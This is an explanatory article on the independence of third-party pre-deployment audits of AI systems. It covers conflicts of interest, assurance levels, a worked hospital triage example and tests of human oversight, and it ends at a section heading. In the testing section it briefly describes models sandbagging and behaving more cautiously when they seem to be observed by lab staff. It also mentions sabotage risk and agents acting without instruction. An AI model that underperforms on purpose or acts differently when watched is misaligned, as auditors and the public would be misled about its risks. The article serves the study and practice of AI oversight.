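# Independence of third-party audits of high-stakes AI systems before deployment

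## What is a third-party pre-deployment audit, and what makes an auditor independent?

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated claims or criteria. It ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. A third-party auditor did not build the system and is not buying or using it. A pre-deployment audit takes place before the system goes into use. Developers of large AI models, governments worried about those models, and legislators concerned about software that screens job applicants have all taken up the idea, borrowing much of its vocabulary from accountancy.

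People in the field often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) interchangeably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that this could make the terms meaningless. The differences matter because each activity supports a different claim.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example by giving it a hundred hacking exercises and counting how many it completes. The score alone does not show whether the model is safe enough to release or whether the developer ran the test properly. An audit checks a claim against evidence, and evaluations are one source of that evidence. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the company's method,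 test results and description of the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts that review among the first audits of a frontier developer, though only at the lowest of the four grades of confidence it proposes.

In certification, a body issues a certificate that an organisation meets a published standard, usually based on an audit. Certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, are a common example. Government testing is evaluation by a state body. Tom's Hardware reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers take part voluntarily, so these tests are not a licence to release a model.

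### First, second and third parties

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the company being audited, the auditee. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three types. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product, often through an internal AI ethics team. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract does the checking, such as a public agency that tests facial recognition software for bias before buying it. Third-party audits are done by "ostensibly independent parties" engaged for the purpose, usually with standards set in advance. The paper's example is the US Food and Drug Administration reviewing a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

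*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) classifies a check by another team in the same company as a second-party audit, while Raji and colleagues would call it first-party. This disagreement matters little, but consultants hired by the auditee are harder to classify. Facebook hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues list the 2018 assessment as a third-party audit, but note that some people would refuse to call such work external oversight because the company pays for it. They also cite HireVue, a seller of software for assessing job candidates, which hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. In their view, the conflicting accounts of that audit show how a company can manipulate a consultant's work when it manages the publication.

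"Third party" describes an auditor's position relative to the developer, and an auditor in that position may or may not be independent.

### Which systems, and before what

High-stakes systems include frontier models, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best in performance. A criminal might use one to mount a cyberattack, or the model might take a harmful and irreversible action that nobody intended. High-stakes systems also include much narrower software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a flat, medical care or parole. Raji and colleagues list fields in which journalists, academics and regulators have exposed biased or harmful systems, including hiring, tenant screening, child welfare, criminal justice and immigration.

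Auditors can often check a hiring tool by comparing how it scores men and women on real or historical applications. They have no such record for judging whether a frontier model would help a terrorist, so they must infer from artificial tests what a determined user could get from the model.

The phrase "before deployment" is ambiguous. Most readers take it to mean before the public can use the system. Brundage and colleagues count a company as deploying a system once anyone, inside or outside the company, can put it to economically relevant use. By that definition, a developer whose own engineers work with a new model has already deployed it, perhaps months before any customer sees it, and some models may never be released at all. An audit just before the public launch comes too late for harm that arises inside the company, such as theft of the model or sabotage by it. The phrase is also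 ambiguous for narrow systems, because a vendor may have already sold a hiring tool to dozens of employers when another employer asks for an audit before first using it.

The end of the pre-deployment period is also unclear, because developers change their systems after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A pre-deployment audit is therefore well defined only if the auditor states which version of the system it covers and which release gate it precedes. A release gate is a point that a system may not pass until a named condition is met.

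Timing also determines who can audit a system. Once a product is public, a journalist or an academic can test it without permission. Before then, Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior*, outsiders have to learn that the system exists and then need either an invitation or a law that gives them access. Most pre-deployment auditors of frontier models have so far been invited.

### Why outsiders have to trust the auditor

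It matters who audits an AI system because outsiders cannot fully check a developer's claims from what it publishes. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons. First, many relevant details are confidential for good reason, since a full description of a model's safeguards, or of how someone might use it to make a biological weapon, would help people who want to misuse it. Second, interpreting what a company can publish often takes expert judgement. Readers of a developer's safety document usually cannot tell under what conditions a test ran, whether its result holds outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

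Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which stand to gain if demand for audits grows, so its support for auditing should be discounted slightly. The point about confidentiality does not depend on that support. An auditor who sees confidential evidence gives the public only a conclusion. Readers who cannot inspect the evidence must rely on the auditor's competence and honesty, so the audit's value to them depends on how good their reasons are for trusting the auditor.

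Independence matters somewhat less when an audit is meant to find faults than when it is meant to provide assurance. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, says third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a company's expertise. A consultant whom the developer chose and paid can still supply expertise. If the consultant finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, users are safer regardless of who hired the consultant. But when an auditor reports no problems, the public has no flaw or repair to examine, so the auditor's independence matters more.

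Independence does not guarantee a good audit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was not paid by the vendors of commercial facial recognition software, but it tested their products regularly for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. After outside researchers published their own audit, known as Gender Shades, the institute measured these differences and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. Raji and colleagues attribute the institute's earlier omission to limited audit capacity.

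### Independence of mind and in appearance

Accountants have worked on auditor independence for longer than anyone in AI, and their international ethics board, IESBA (2025), divides it into two parts. Independence of mind is a mental state that lets the auditor reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. The third party here is an imagined observer, not the auditor. This observer need not be an accountant, but understands the subject and weighs all the relevant facts that the auditor knows or ought to know.

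The profession requires independence in appearance as well as independence of mind because nobody can inspect a state of mind. An honest auditor who owns shares in the client does not appear independent, and investors are right to discount the report because they cannot tell that auditor from a dishonest one. Appearance is judged from the viewpoint of an informed observer, but real observers of AI audits are mostly uninformed because developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and developers sometimes do not even name the evaluators they used. An auditor may therefore look independent only because conflicts of interest have not been disclosed.

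IESBA sorts the circumstances that endanger independence into five threats. Its own examples come from accounting, but all five have close counterparts in AI.

A *self-interest threat* arises when a financial or other interest could sway the auditor's judgement. Many people who know enough to audit a frontier developer used to work for one and still hold its shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them, because a full ban might leave too few qualified people. The fee is also an interest, even when it does not depend on the result, because a satisfied client is more likely to hire the auditor again. The best evidence on how much such payments bias findings comes from outside AI.

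A *self-review threat* arises when auditors judge their own earlier work. For example, a firm that helps a developer design its tests for dangerous capabilities, and a year later audits whether those tests are adequate, would have to criticize its own work to report a flaw. The classic example is Arthur Andersen, auditor of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal. Andersen had helped design some of the work it audited. Enron paid the firm about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to figures cited by Brundage and colleagues.

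Auditors can also become advocates for the client, which IESBA calls an *advocacy threat*. IESBA's examples include lobbying for legislation on a client's behalf and speaking for the client in litigation. An AI evaluator would face this threat if it cleared a model for release and then testified for the developer in a lawsuit over harm the model had caused. This is a realistic prospect because Brundage and colleagues list evidentiary support in court among the benefits that audits offer to developers.

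The *familiarity threat* comes from long or close acquaintance, which can make an auditor too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. The frontier AI field is small, and people move between developers and evaluators and often know each other socially. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators whose staff work inside a developer with access close to that of employees. They see far more than a visitor would, but regular contact with the people whose work they judge can increase the familiarity threat.

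The last threat is the *intimidation threat*, where actual or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. The pressure can be unspoken, because an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test the next model knows that the developer might refuse after a harsh report. One of IESBA's examples is an accountant who feels pressed to agree with the client because the client knows more about the matter in question. The example fits AI closely, since a frontier developer nearly always knows more about its model than an evaluator who has had it for three weeks.

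One circumstance, such as dependence on access, can create several threats at once. Under the IESBA code, an auditor must judge how serious each threat is, then remove its cause, reduce it to an acceptable level with safeguards (such as having a second firm redo part of the work), or decline the job. Although threats vary in seriousness, the auditor is ultimately judged either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) objects to this and proposes grading independence instead. It also finds the accountants' concept too narrow for AI because it covers only people and money, whereas an auditor may rely on the same underlying model as the system under audit, or on logs that system produced.

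### Who the auditors are

Specialised non-profits do much of the private auditing of frontier models. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR had 21 to 50 staff at the start of 2026, and Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI models, had about 15 to 20. Others work on a single risk, such as SecureBio, which covers biology.

Government institutes can be larger. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its US counterpart, CAISI, has far fewer resources. By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according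 to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Government testers don't need developers' fees, but they answer to political superiors, and the five threats apply to that relationship too.

The rest are accounting, law and security firms. Security firms have an established business in testing computer networks and checking companies against standards such as ISO 27001, but far fewer can judge risks specific to AI, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

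Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people work full-time on the independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) cites a British government study that found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK alone, with revenues of just over £1 billion. But only 84 of those firms specialise in AI assurance, and the count covers goods and services for all kinds of AI systems, so it gives little idea of how many firms could audit a frontier developer.

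Demand for the few auditors who can do this work is about to rise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Having so few clients makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm whose only income was equal fees from those six companies would get nearly 17 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

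## What stages does an audit go through before a system is released?

An audit begins with the choice of an auditor. The parties then settle the scope, the criteria and the terms of access. The auditor runs tests, the company points out factual errors, the auditor reports, the company makes repairs, and somebody decides whether to release the system. If the system later changes, it needs checking again. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a standard process that covers scoping, access, evidence gathering, analysis, verification, monitoring and reporting. Consistent steps would let an overseer check the auditors' work and let readers compare companies. At present, developers and evaluators generally negotiate each engagement separately.

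An invented example shows how the stages work. A software vendor has built a system that ranks patients in a hospital emergency department by urgency. The system runs on a language model licensed from a frontier developer and reads the nurse's notes and measurements such as pulse and temperature. The vendor claims that it puts at least 98% of patients who need immediate care into its top category. The hospital wants an outside audit before it uses the system to set the order in which patients are seen.

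### Choosing the auditor and setting the scope

The vendor picks and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. The vendor can therefore influence the result before testing begins, by asking several firms how they would approach the job and hiring the least demanding. Brundage and colleagues think standard contract terms would limit this shopping around, since every auditor would have the same minimum access and duty to report. If the hospital chose the auditor, the vendor would lose this influence, although a hospital that has already announced its new system may not want bad news either.

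The vendor and the auditor then agree on the scope (which parts of the system and which risks the audit covers) and the criteria (what counts as good enough). Criteria can come from laws, technical standards or the company's own promises. Frontier AI has no accepted criteria, and Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026. Auditors can use the company's own claims as criteria, as METR does when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but a company that claims little can then pass easily.

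The hospital vendor's claim covers only patients who need immediate care. An audit of that claim alone could confirm the figure and miss a man with a slow internal bleed who waits six hours in the middle of the queue. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

A narrow scope can also lead to what they call an abstraction error, where the auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part. An auditor may find that a developer's best-known model is well controlled but not examine a riskier internal version, or find that its public service is secure when thieves can still reach the servers that store the model. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. In the hospital, an accurate ranking could still be dangerous if the screen in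 the ward shows only the first ten names.

### Dividing the audit into steps and layers

Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically assess risk in two steps. They first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. If it has, they add mitigations, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and then assess whether these work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Internal teams carry out both steps. The developer may also bring in outsiders at either step, and it decides when they examine the system and how deeply.

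The mitigation step follows only if the model crosses the threshold, so a mistake in the capability step can cause it to be skipped. A developer that underestimates how much its model can reveal about pathogens may never check whether its safeguards would stop a terrorist. Outsiders are therefore especially useful when a model scores just below a threshold, and the Forum suggests rerunning the tests then. The hospital's auditor can follow the same order, first measuring how often the ranking is wrong and then how often nurses catch the errors.

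*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides audits into three types by what the auditor examines. A governance audit covers the organisation that designs and supplies the model. A model audit covers the model after its initial training and before release. An application audit covers a product built on the model. The results of each audit are used in the others.

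In the hospital example, these layers belong to two companies. The vendor can give the auditor access to its own product, but not to the frontier developer's offices or the internals of the licensed model. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. The hospital's auditor must either rely on another auditor's work or tell readers that nobody has checked the developer's layer.

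### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same scope can still deserve different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence, called AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), to show the difference. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
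|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company states, including that staff do what the documents describe | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, testing records, records of decisions, staff interviews | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
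| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

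The main division is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, an auditor can find mistakes and sloppiness but will probably miss deliberate deception. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the team had reproduced the company's own tests. Neither could rule out a second, undisclosed model. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, and someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-resourced company or state determined to cheat, and the paper suggests that it could one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

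Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. For example, they suggest counting a company among the most advanced if, in the past year, it produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

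Access has since improved in at least one case. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. That access exceeds what AAL-1 requires, but the level also depends on what the auditor verifies. An AAL-2 auditor must reproduce a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model under audit is the one in use.

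The levels apply to frontier developers, so the hospital can use only the reasoning behind them. In a light audit, the vendor would supply the test cases and the auditor would read the vendor's documents. In a deeper audit, the auditor would get patient records directly from the hospital and interview the nurses. The hospital asks for the deeper audit because a patient in the wrong place in the queue could die.

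### Access and testing

The company strongly influences access because it holds the evidence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams and sample data from earlier tests. It also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. At METR's request, Anthropic completed an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which the conclusion was likely to depend. METR could not publish the answers, so readers know which assumptions it asked about but not what Anthropic replied.

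Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. When a company refuses a request without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could benefit from withholding its most damaging evidence.

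In the hospital, access to records limits what the auditor can conclude. Suppose the vendor supplies records for 50 patients who needed immediate care, and the system puts all 50 in the top category. A system that misses 6 such patients in 100 would still get all 50 right about one time in twenty. With 150 records, a system that misses 2 in 100 has about the same chance of a perfect score. The auditor therefore needs at least 150 such records, with no misses, to support the vendor's claim with the usual 95 per cent confidence, and a vendor that supplies only 50 weakens the audit even if it hides nothing.

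The auditor should decide what to measure before running any tests. *Best Practice*, guidance on automated tests of language models from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends that evaluators first state why they are testing, define what they want to measure, check that the test measures it, and then write down the procedure. Brundage and colleagues also suggest registering the procedure in advance, so that nobody can change the pass mark after seeing the results.

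For the hospital, the hard part is defining urgency. If the auditor uses the nurses' rankings, a system that copies the nurses' mistakes will score well. If the auditor uses what happened to the patients afterwards, some who were in danger will look like minor cases because doctors treated them quickly. The auditor therefore asks a panel of doctors to judge each record without seeing the system's ranking. The vendor may comment on the definition of urgency but should not choose it.

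Another problem is that testing may not reveal everything a frontier model can do. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, so evaluators have to try different prompts and settings, a process called elicitation. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. Auditors may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public will if a model can tell who they are.

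The company can also distort the tests, for instance by watching them and then training the model on the questions. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work in a secure environment the company cannot observe, and that the company promise not to keep or train on the test material. The hospital's auditor also tests whether nurses can override the ranking and examines who at the vendor may approve a release.

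### Corrections and the report

Before publishing the report, the auditor shows the company a draft. The company may correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to the provisional conclusions. This is fair, because an outsider can easily misread internal records, but it also gives the company a chance to persuade the auditor to drop an unfavorable finding.

The hospital's auditor has tested the system on 400 patients who needed immediate care. The system missed 14 of them, or 3.5 per cent, but the vendor claims it misses no more than 2 per cent. The vendor shows that two of the 14 were recorded as needing immediate care because of clerical errors. The auditor removes them, which leaves 12 misses among 398 patients, or 3 per cent. The vendor then points out that nine of the 12 were over 80 and asks the auditor to exclude that age group as unrepresentative. Without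 the 98 patients over 80, the system would have missed 3 of 300, or 1 per cent, and would have met the vendor's claim. The auditor should accept the removal of the two patients because it corrects a fact. Excluding the age group would change the criteria after the test, so the auditor should refuse that request and record it in the report.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report changed considerably at this stage. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. According to METR, Anthropic's final report dealt with many of the points METR had raised, so the lower count partly reflects corrections. But these mostly corrected a document arguing that the models were safe, rather than making the models safer. METR (2026) later published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6,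 with an appendix on the differences, which helps readers judge such changes.

The auditor decides the final report's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want every report to include its scope and exclusions, assurance level, conclusions and reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommended fixes. The company's board would receive the full text, and the public would get a summary that the auditor attests is fair.

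The company may still control how much of the reasoning the public sees. In 2025 METR judged Anthropic's redactions to its own report small and reasonable. A year later, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that redactions had affected the supporting evidence, but readers could not check much of its reasoning.

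Auditors do publish unfavourable conclusions under such terms. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. Its criticisms included the company's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

### Remedy and the release decision

The auditor recommends fixes, and the company usually decides which to make. Frontier audits often give the company time to make them before the results are published, which gives it a reason to act quickly. But a clean final report may not show how bad the system was when the audit began, unless it also describes the faults the company has since fixed.

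The hospital vendor adjusts its software to give more weight to warning signs in patients over 80. The auditor then tests the new version on 400 fresh cases instead of just rerunning the nine that failed. Moving some patients up a queue pushes others down, so the repair could harm people whom the old version ranked correctly. The vendor has also seen the earlier test records and could have tuned the system to them. The auditor finds two misses in the fresh cases, which supports the claim. If the auditor had designed the repair, it would have been reviewing its own work in this second test.

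The audit works as a release gate because the system would have stayed out of live use if the new version had failed too. Under the hospital's contract, the system may not order a live queue until the auditor has confirmed the 98 per cent claim for the exact version installed. The hospital enforces this condition, and the vendor cannot waive it. Without that clause, the vendor could have treated the audit as advice and switched the system on with a 3 per cent miss rate.

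A developer can also promise not to release a model until it passes certain tests, and an outside auditor can check whether the developer kept that promise. But the developer may be able to change the requirement or grant itself an exception, so this is a weaker safeguard than a requirement controlled by a buyer or, under some laws, a public authority.

Much of the outside scrutiny of frontier models has been advisory. METR's 2025 review drew on the behaviour of models that Anthropic had already deployed, so it could not have delayed their release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed models as they stood on 15 July but was published on 5 November, nearly four months later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. METR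 also tests some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026.

According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers have found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed. The developers were free to ignore the findings, and outsiders rarely learn how often developers do so.

### When the conclusion expires

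An audit's conclusion holds only for the version tested. A developer can change a system's behaviour without retraining the model, by rewriting its standing instructions, relaxing a filter or connecting it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They want every conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire automatically when one stops being true.

A minor update need not invalidate the whole audit if the auditor has specified in advance which changes would leave the conclusion valid. Anthropic claimed that its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 also covered later models within a stated range. METR examined that claim separately and agreed that Claude Opus 4.1 fell within the range, based partly on nonpublic information. Because the company benefits from a wide range, the auditor needs to test the range's limits as well as the original system.

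Brundage and colleagues propose matching each check to how quickly its subject changes, since repeating a full audit after every change would be slow and expensive. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture and the rules for approving releases, once or twice a year. A new model, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover what can change from day to day, such as settings and patterns of use.

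Auditors already do some of the first two kinds of work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not they were about to release anything. But METR's tests of new models before release follow the developers' timetables. Continuous outside monitoring is much less developed. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that assessments were one-off and that companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

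The hospital needs all three kinds of check. Once a year, the auditor reviews how the vendor handles complaints and how often nurses override the ranking. Six months after installation, the frontier developer replaces the language model underneath the product. The vendor's own code is unchanged, but the product is no longer the version that was audited, so the contract requires a new test before the hospital accepts the update. Software also tracks the share of patients in the top category every day. If that share, normally near 12 per cent, falls to 7 per cent one day, the hospital goes back to ranking by hand until someone finds out why.

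## How do auditors test whether people can control the system?

A human-control test checks whether people can understand, interrupt, override or shut down an AI system in practice. In the hospital, those people are the nurses, who have to notice when the software has put a very sick patient too far down the queue and move that patient up. At a frontier developer, they are the company's own staff, who have to notice when an AI agent the company uses does something nobody asked for, and stop it. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Psychologists have studied people in the nurses' position for decades, and auditors can use their methods. Tests of a developer's control over its agents are much newer, and experts have not agreed on how to run them.

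### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's official online text as of July 2026, lists five things that people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do. The high-risk category includes some systems used in medicine, hiring, credit scoring and education. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot a malfunction, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations), and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be free to disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and able to interrupt the system, with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

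Auditors have to add a lot to these requirements before they can test a system against them. The article gives no detection rate or time limit, and it requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The only number it sets is for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work. The article requires only awareness of automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much, and a nurse who is aware of it can still trust the system too much.

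Article 14 also divides oversight between two organisations. The provider (here, the vendor) builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer (the hospital) to carry out. An auditor who visits only the vendor can inspect the override function but won't learn whether the night shift has enough nurses to use it.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of human oversight to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that overseers have had adequate training and a warning about overtrusting AI, and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, real overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when they should and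 override correctly.

Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but a hospital could satisfy every item even if its nurses never caught an error. Adding items, such as the skills each overseer needs or the longest time anyone may spend watching a screen, helps only a little, because there would always be something else to add. Experiments measure whether people catch errors, but they require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one ward may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them when the software or the staff change.

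Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. The harm that a missed error could cause seems a better reason to run one, because a company with excellent paperwork will get a clear result from a checklist whether or not its overseers can control the system.

A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), lists 32 kinds of document that could help to show compliance. For the power to interrupt a system, these include manuals in which the provider describes the mechanism. An auditor who only reads the manual is taking the company's word that the mechanism works. Manuals, training records and job descriptions nearly always come from the company, so even in a light audit, the auditor should personally use the mechanism to interrupt the system and ask a few overseers to explain outputs they have not seen before.

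Experiments also need a right answer to compare the overseers' decisions with. A panel of doctors can say which patients needed immediate care. For a hiring tool, the overseer may be expected to catch unfair rankings, but the common definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, so the auditor has to choose one before the test. Otherwise, as Langer and colleagues warn, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

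### How strong is automation bias?

In experiments, even qualified people have often followed a machine's bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade how suspicious each one was on a standard scale. Each image had a suggested grade beside it that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

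Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80 per cent of the time when the machine's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the right grade only 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced 46 per cent. An auditor using a checklist would have missed this and recorded only that a trained specialist had full authority to disagree with the machine.

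The study was small, and its radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful. On the other hand, nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. A good tool makes far fewer mistakes, and people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them. Auditors therefore can't infer much about any particular hospital from the exact percentages, which is a reason to test its own staff.

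### Seeded errors in the hospital

AESIA suggests that high-risk systems include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice. Its example is a smart insulin pump that proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, since a deliberate error in live use could hurt someone. The guide doesn't set a pass mark or a time limit, so the hospital's auditor has to set both.

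The auditor loads past patient records into a test copy of the software. Twenty nurses each work through 60 records. In each set of 60, the auditor has moved five patients who needed immediate care into a lower category, which makes 100 planted errors among 1,200 rankings. The nurses know that they are taking part in a test, but not how many errors there are or where they are.

The time limit depends on how soon the patients need treatment. Suppose the panel of doctors says these patients must be in treatment within ten minutes of entering the queue, and that moving a patient and fetching a doctor takes six minutes. The nurse then has four minutes to notice and correct the error.

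The hospital decides that nurses must catch at least 80 per cent of errors in time. A somewhat worse team could catch 80 out of 100 by luck, so the auditor sets the pass mark at 87 before the first session. A team whose true rate was exactly 80 per cent would reach that mark less than one time in twenty. This calculation treats the 100 errors as independent, but each nurse sees five of them, so a cautious auditor would recruit more nurses. Nurses may also wrongly override no more than 5 per cent of the correct rankings, because a nurse who moved everybody to the top would catch every seeded error.

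The nurses wrongly override 44 of the 1,100 correct rankings, or 4 per cent, which is within the limit. They notice 92 of the seeded errors but correct only 84 in time. In five of the other eight cases, the nurse hesitates too long, and in three, the software requires a supervisor's approval, which comes too late. The hospital fails the test, although it would have passed if the auditor had counted errors noticed instead of errors corrected.

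The vendor removes the approval step, and the auditor repeats the test with new records and different nurses. The nurses notice 95 errors and correct 91 in time, so the hospital passes.

A pass in the test room still overstates how well the nurses will protect patients. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) suggest a rough measure that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Here, coverage is the share of rankings that a nurse looks at in time to change them. If coverage is 90 per cent on a busy ward, and the nurses notice 95 per cent of the errors they look at and correct 96 per cent of those in time, the product is about 82 per cent. Suppose 1,000 patients need immediate care and the software misplaces 20 of them, the most that the vendor's claim allows. The nurses would correct about 16 of these errors in time, and about four patients would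 be left waiting.

Even that estimate is probably generous, because one in 12 rankings in the test was wrong. If about 12 per cent of patients need immediate care and the software misplaces 2 per cent of those, a nurse would see such an error only about once in 400 patients. The auditor can make the test more realistic by adding sessions with no errors, but cannot make it as monotonous as a month of real work.

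For the result to be reliable, the auditor must choose the records, place the errors, watch the sessions and time the corrections. The auditor should also pick the nurses from the rota, including the night shift, because the hospital may otherwise send its best nurses. The vendor supplies the test copy and says it matches the installed product, which the auditor can check by running the same records through both. Coverage is harder to observe, so the figure usually comes from the system's own logs, which the vendor could alter.

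AESIA wants the system to record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. These logs become more useful after installation, when an auditor can count how often nurses overrode the system. A low count could mean either that the software made few errors or that the nurses missed its errors.

### Why a stop button proves little

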